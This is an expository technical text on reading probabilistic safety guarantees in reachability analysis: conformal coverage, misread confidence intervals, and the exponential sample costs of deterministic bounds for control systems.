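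Some readers take a failure rate per run as a promise about a particular run or a whole fleet. At α = 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 runs may break the error bound. If runs are independent and each has a 5% chance of breaking the bound, at least one of the first 14 will probably break it. But there is also a 60% chance that the first ten all stay within it, so a short demonstration can easily make the system look perfect.

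*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a similar mistake, in which people describe the coverage guarantee, which is an average, as if it applied to one specific prediction set. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of this average guarantee, which researchers often cite to justify conformal prediction.

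People can also make the opposite mistake of treating α as the expected crash rate. A run that exceeds the error bound may still stay in the tube, and a run that leaves the tube may still avoid every obstacle. A thousand flights without a crash would therefore not contradict a guarantee with α = 0.05.

### Words carried over from the proof

In reachability analysis, "verified" means that no run of the model can reach an unsafe state, and a hard constraint is one that no run may violate. Papers about probabilistic guarantees often use the same terms. The table compares the abstracts of four recent papers with the guarantees the papers give. One is *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on functions that prove a system can stay safe from a given set of states.

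| Paper | Abstract | Guarantee in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Waite and colleagues | "tighter safety guarantees", without mentioning a probability | A random run stays in the computed sets with probability at least 1−α |
| Huang and colleagues | The sets contain the whole trajectory with a PAC guarantee | As above, with confidence 1−δ over the calibration data |
| *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* | "provably safe control" and "sound probabilistic safety guarantees" | A lower bound on the probability that a random run is safe |
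| Wang and colleagues | A certificate "guarantees that a system meets its safety specification" | For the learned certificates tested, a limit on the share of unsafe starts |

Huang and colleagues describe their guarantee most precisely. Waite and colleagues leave the probability out of their abstract but explain in their introduction that the guarantee holds with a probability the user chooses.

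The abstract of *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* makes clear that the guarantees are probabilistic, but the paper's list of contributions includes a method to "enforce hard safety constraints". Elsewhere, the researchers write that guaranteeing perfect safety is impractical and that they aim for a high probability of safety instead, so a careful reader would not be misled for long. They also use "hard" accurately to describe simulated tasks that end at the first violation.

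Wang and colleagues distinguish clearly between probabilistic and worst-case verification, and explain that learned certificates carry no guarantee until someone verifies them. In a racing-car study, they simulated two seconds of driving from each of a million starting states and reported the size of each verified set as a "certified lower bound". They add in a footnote that up to 1% of the certified set may still be unsafe.

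Subtracting the unsafe 1% of the certified set hardly changes the reported sizes. The largest set averaged 51.5% of the drivable region, and would still average 51.0%. But an individual car inside the set could be in that 1%, so being in the set doesn't guarantee that the car is safe. The simulations also covered only two seconds, whereas the tutorial focuses on safety over unlimited time.

The label "unsafe" can also mislead, because the algorithm of Geng and colleagues applies it to every cell it cannot verify as safe. "Not proved safe" would be more accurate. In the pendulum test with several networks and the trajectory bound, the algorithm labeled about a fifth of the truly safe cells unsafe.

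### How researchers read confidence intervals

Research on confidence intervals suggests that experts can make such misreadings too. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. The true value is fixed, while the interval changes with the data. Similarly, new calibration data would change the tube in a combined guarantee but not the real system's reachable set.

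*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In the best-known study of confidence intervals, Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) told nearly 600 Dutch students and researchers that an experiment had produced a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Participants then judged six statements about this result, all of which Hoekstra's team considered false.

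*A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* reports that students and researchers accepted, on average, three of six incorrect statements about confidence intervals. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference.

A 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 can be misread to mean that the true mean lies in that range with 95% probability, or that it would fall there in 95% of repeated experiments. Both readings attach the probability to the fixed mean instead of the procedure that produces the interval. The quantifier swap similarly attaches a probability for random runs to the fixed reachable set.

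The headline result is weaker evidence than it appears. Someone guessing at random would reject all six statements with probability 1/64 (1.6%) and accept three on average. We cannot tell from these two figures alone whether respondents firmly hold a misconception or are just unsure.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the design may have produced the result. Every item was a misinterpretation, so participants had no correct statement to accept, and some items also have a defensible reading. They repeated the study with two correct statements added. Lytsy and colleagues report that about 50% to 80% of the first-year students in this replication still accepted each original statement.

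Miller and Ulrich also argued that some of the statements could be read as correct. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply to their criticism, points out that people who rated their own expertise higher were no more likely to accept the two statements Miller and Ulrich defended. Participants accepted the statement about repeated experiments even more often, although the reply calls it nonsense.

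The reply also examines the answers of 151 participants who were not students. They gave 37 of the 64 possible combinations of answers. The most common was to accept all six statements, which 11% of them did, compared with the 1.6% expected from random guessing. Participants therefore weren't simply guessing, but they didn't share a single misconception either.

Later studies found similar difficulties. In two Chinese samples of 362 and 1,479 participants, about 90% or more accepted at least one false statement, but this is also a weak measure because 98% of random guessers would do the same. Studies by Cumming and colleagues found a more specific error. Many of the researchers they surveyed believed that a 95% confidence interval would contain the average from a repeated experiment about 95% of the time, when the correct figure is about 83%.

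Presentation can also affect how people read a result. In one set of studies, 39% of students took a statistically non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. Lytsy and colleagues conclude that confidence intervals reduce some misreadings but do not eliminate them. These studies did not test reachability guarantees, so they provide only indirect evidence about how engineers read such guarantees. But they suggest that authors should not rely on readers' expertise to correct loose wording.

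### A full statement of a combined guarantee

Suppose an engineer calibrates the one-dimensional surrogate with 100 runs and α = δ = 0.05, and the second-largest score gives a threshold of 0.1. A full statement of the guarantee is:

> With 95% confidence over the random draw of the 100 calibration runs, a new run under the same conditions, starting at a uniformly random point between 0.8 and 1.2, has at least a 95% probability of staying below 1.4 at all ten time steps.

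Each part of the sentence prevents a different misreading.

| Wording | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| "With 95% confidence over the random draw of the 100 calibration runs" | The computed threshold certainly covers 95% of runs |
| "a new run" | The tube contains all runs |
| "starts at a uniformly random point", "under the same conditions" | The probability also applies to the worst start, a new controller or stronger wind |
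| "at least 95%" | No run can fail, or exactly 5% will |
| "at all ten time steps" | The 95% applies to each step separately, or includes the time between steps |

Huang and colleagues follow their main theorem with a similar sentence. It states the confidence over the calibration data, refers to a new trajectory and the distribution it is drawn from, and requires that trajectory to stay in the sets at every step. Outside a technical paper, an author would also need to describe the distribution, since most readers will not know which starting states and controllers it includes.

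An abstract may have room for only a shorter version: "With 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs under the calibration conditions stay safe for ten steps." For a fleet operator, the author could add that this allows about 50 failures per 1,000 runs.

The deterministic result should have its own sentence: "Every run that starts between 0.8 and 1.2 stays below 1.4 at all ten steps if its prediction error never exceeds 0.1." The word "every" is correct here because the sentence includes the condition on prediction error, which the calibration data can support only with some probability.

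## What it would take to make the guarantee deterministic

The combined guarantee is probabilistic because some runs may have a prediction error above the threshold. An engineer could make it deterministic by choosing a threshold that no run's error can exceed. Calibration data alone cannot establish such a threshold, because a new run could have a larger error than every recorded run. With Gaussian noise, no finite threshold would be large enough.

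If the noise is bounded or absent, a large enough threshold exists, but the engineer has to find it. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) argue that finding it requires an extra assumption about the system and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the state dimension.

### How large a rare error can be

The extra assumption is usually a Lipschitz constant. If a function h has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most Lr.

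For a system without noise, let x be the starting state and let h(x) be the score of the run from x minus the threshold q. The run breaks the error bound when h(x) is positive. If h changes slowly with x, a run can break the bound by a large amount only if runs from many nearby starting states break it too.

Dietrich and colleagues calculate how much protection this gives, assuming that starting states are spread uniformly over the d-dimensional unit ball (all points within distance 1 of the origin). Their lemma states that a function with Lipschitz constant L that is positive on only a fraction ε of this ball can still reach a value of Lε^(1/d).

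The proof constructs such a function, a cone-shaped peak h(x) = s − L‖x‖. Its value is s at the centre and falls at rate L in every direction, so its Lipschitz constant is L. It is positive exactly on the ball ‖x‖ < s/L. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so this ball fills a fraction (s/L)^d of the unit ball. Setting that fraction equal to ε gives s = Lε^(1/d).

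With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the peak's height is about 0.03 for d = 2, 0.32 for d = 6 and 0.56 for d = 12. In twelve dimensions, a ball with 56% of the radius has a thousandth of the volume. A bound that fails for one start in a thousand can therefore fail by more than half the amount that h can change between the centre and the edge.

The peak can be even higher near the edge of the initial set. If the starting states fill a box, a peak at a corner can be twice as high as one at the centre for the same ε, because only 1/2^d of its base lies inside the box.

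### How many samples would rule it out

If n random runs all stay within the threshold, the engineer can conclude that ε is at most roughly 1/n. But another run could still exceed the threshold by as much as L(1/n)^(1/d). To be sure that no run exceeds it by more than γ, the engineer needs at least (L/γ)^d runs.

The table shows this count for L = 1 and γ = 0.1, with the flying time for a drone whose runs last five seconds.

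| State dimension | Runs | Flying time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 58 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 158,000 years |

Halving γ multiplies the number of runs by 2^d, or 4,096 in twelve dimensions. By comparison, 59 runs are enough for a training-conditional guarantee with α = δ = 0.05 in any dimension.

Choosing the starting states deliberately still requires a number of runs that grows exponentially with the dimension d. A peak of height γ has a base of radius γ/L, and runs that start outside the base are unaffected by it. To rule out every such peak, the engineer needs a tested start within γ/L of every possible start, so balls of radius γ/L around the tested starts must cover the unit ball. Each has a fraction (γ/L)^d of the unit ball's volume, so at least (L/γ)^d are needed. Using earlier results to choose the next start doesn't help, because the results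 don't depend on where the peak is until a run starts inside its base.

With random starts and a known L, the engineer can enlarge the threshold to cover every run, but only with confidence 1−δ, because the random draw may have left a large gap between starts. Placing the starts on a regular grid eliminates the random draw, and with it δ. Both approaches require L and a number of runs that grows like (L/γ)^d, which is why Dietrich and colleagues conclude that removing one layer of probability is about as demanding as removing both.

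Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe both approaches and agree that the effort required grows exponentially. But they see more value in removing only the violation probability, since this rules out rare failures that could be critical. The remaining δ is easy to reduce, so a guarantee that covers every run with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ may be almost as useful as a deterministic one. Dietrich and colleagues think the extra effort is rarely justified when a sampling-based method is acceptable. They add that an engineer who knows L can often compute a conventional deterministic overapproximation anyway.

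### When a deterministic bound is cheap

The grid works well in one dimension. Suppose the engineer tests the water tank from 100 evenly spaced temperatures between 9 and 11 degrees, so that every start in that range is within 0.01 degrees of a tested one. The largest error in these runs is 1.414 degrees. Cooling shrinks temperature differences, so changing the start by one degree changes the error by less than one degree, and L = 1 is safe. A threshold of 1.414 + 0.01, or about 1.42 degrees, therefore covers every start, if the tank has no noise and the thermometer is exact. The threshold for the 95% guarantee was 1.40. The same spacing in six dimensions would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs.

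The exponential requirement also assumes that L is all the engineer knows about the system. Samari and colleagues describe methods that use more specific knowledge. If a system is linear, with x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t and no noise, the engineer can calculate A and B exactly from as many independent measurements as there are state variables and inputs combined. For 12 state variables and four inputs, 16 steps of a single run can be enough.

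Monotone systems are another exception. In these systems, a run that starts higher than another stays higher. The tank is monotone, so two runs, from 9 and 11 degrees, are enough to show that every run starting in that range ends between 4.47 and 5.46 degrees. In more dimensions, if the system preserves the order of every state variable, the runs from the lowest and highest corners of the initial box bound all the others.

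In their 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues write that methods exploiting system structure, including those based on zonotopes, need data that grow exponentially with the state dimension. This claim is too broad because it does not apply to linear systems. It is more accurate for the nonlinear versions of the zonotope methods, which need a Lipschitz constant and data that cover the state space.

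### Covering every run of a noisy system

Noise leaves even a linear system's matrices uncertain. Huang and colleagues compared their calibrated sets with an older deterministic method, matrix-zonotope reachability, which accounts for this uncertainty by using a family of possible models. Both methods used the same 200 trajectories of a linear system with five state variables.

| | Same noise value added to all variables | Separate noise value for each variable |
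|---|---|---|
| Largest noise value | 0.005 | 0.0173 |
| Volume of deterministic sets relative to calibrated sets | 2.6 times | 47 million times |
| Equivalent width in each direction | 1.2 times | 34 times |

The second kind of noise was both larger and less constrained, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

The deterministic sets are larger partly because they cover every trajectory within the stated limits, instead of 95% of those from the calibration distribution. However, covering every noise sequence explains little of the factor of 47 million. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for the same benchmark system. According to these equations, the worst noise sequence can push a variable at most about 1.6 times as far as three standard deviations of the accumulated noise.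 If the engineer knew the equations exactly, sets covering every noise sequence would probably be only a few times larger in volume than the calibrated ones.

Most of the enlargement comes from uncertainty about the model, because the larger a set is, the more this uncertainty enlarges it at the next step. The method also allows a different model at each step, although the real system follows only one. With the second kind of noise, the volume of the deterministic sets grew by a factor of 3.1 million between the first and fifth steps, while the volume of the calibrated sets grew by a factor of 2.2. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the final deterministic set by only 16%.

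These figures come from one linear system over a short horizon, so the ratio could be very different for other systems or longer horizons. Zhang and colleagues also show that part of the enlargement can be avoided. Their deterministic method multiplies sets and model families without approximation, and it discards models that new data rule out. It produced visibly smaller sets than the older method on the same linear system and on a polynomial system with two state variables.

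But their linear test used only the first kind of noise, for which the older sets were only 2.6 times as large as the calibrated ones, so it is unclear how much the new method would reduce the factor of 47 million. The new method also takes more computation. In one polynomial example it needed two seconds, compared with 0.004 seconds for the older method.

### Systems that bring runs together

Suppose a neural ODE's rate of change is wrong by at most b at every state the real system visits. An inequality in *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) then implies that the trajectory error after time t is at most b(e^(Lt) − 1)/L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound is deterministic if b is, but L can greatly exaggerate how far errors grow.

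In the tank example, the surrogate's rate of change is wrong by at most 3.3 degrees per hour and L = 1, so the bound after an hour is 5.67 degrees. The actual error is at most 1.42 degrees. The formula allows for the surrogate driving nearby temperatures apart, but this surrogate brings them together.

A one-sided Lipschitz constant μ limits only how fast runs move apart, and it is negative if they converge. The tank's surrogate has μ = −1. Using μ instead of L lowers the bound to 3.3 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 2.09 degrees.

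*Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows that convergence also reduces the number of samples needed to locate a reachable set. In one test with two state variables and μ = −1, reaching a fixed accuracy took about 30,000 samples at time 0 but about 100 at time 2.75. In the worst case, the number still grows exponentially with dimension. The paper's lower bound applies to methods that use only the endpoints of independent random runs, so methods that use a model or choose their samples adaptively may need fewer.

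Real systems may also be easier than the worst case. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with four, six and eight state variables. Their fitted error curves imply that halving the error took about 8, 16 and 25 times as many samples, compared with 16, 64 and 256 times at a rate of 2^d. Shifting half the samples towards the edge of the reachable set lowered the factors to about 5, 11 and 19. These are measured averages, so they cannot prove that a set contains every run.

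### Where the constants come from

A deterministic guarantee depends on its assumed constants being correct. Huang and colleagues note that engineers in practice choose a noise bound from data or judgement, and that the guarantee fails if any noise exceeds it. The Lipschitz constant L raises the same problem. *Certified Feedforward Tracking for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that L is known for an unknown system and suggests scenario optimization to estimate it, but that estimate would again hold only with some probability. The steepest slope between recorded runs can only underestimate L, and the engineer may have no runs where the system changes fastest.

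Some systems have no Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues' nonlinear test system contains a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero, and every trajectory crosses that point. Lipschitz-based methods cannot handle it, but the calibrated sets contained 99.96% of new trajectories.

An engineer who has trustworthy equations can avoid sampling. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) trains a network to imitate known equations, then uses a verification tool to prove a bound on the difference between the two at every state in a region. Adding this bound to the network's reachability computation gives a deterministic guarantee about the original equations. If those equations only approximate a physical machine, the engineer still has to bound the difference between the equations and the machine.
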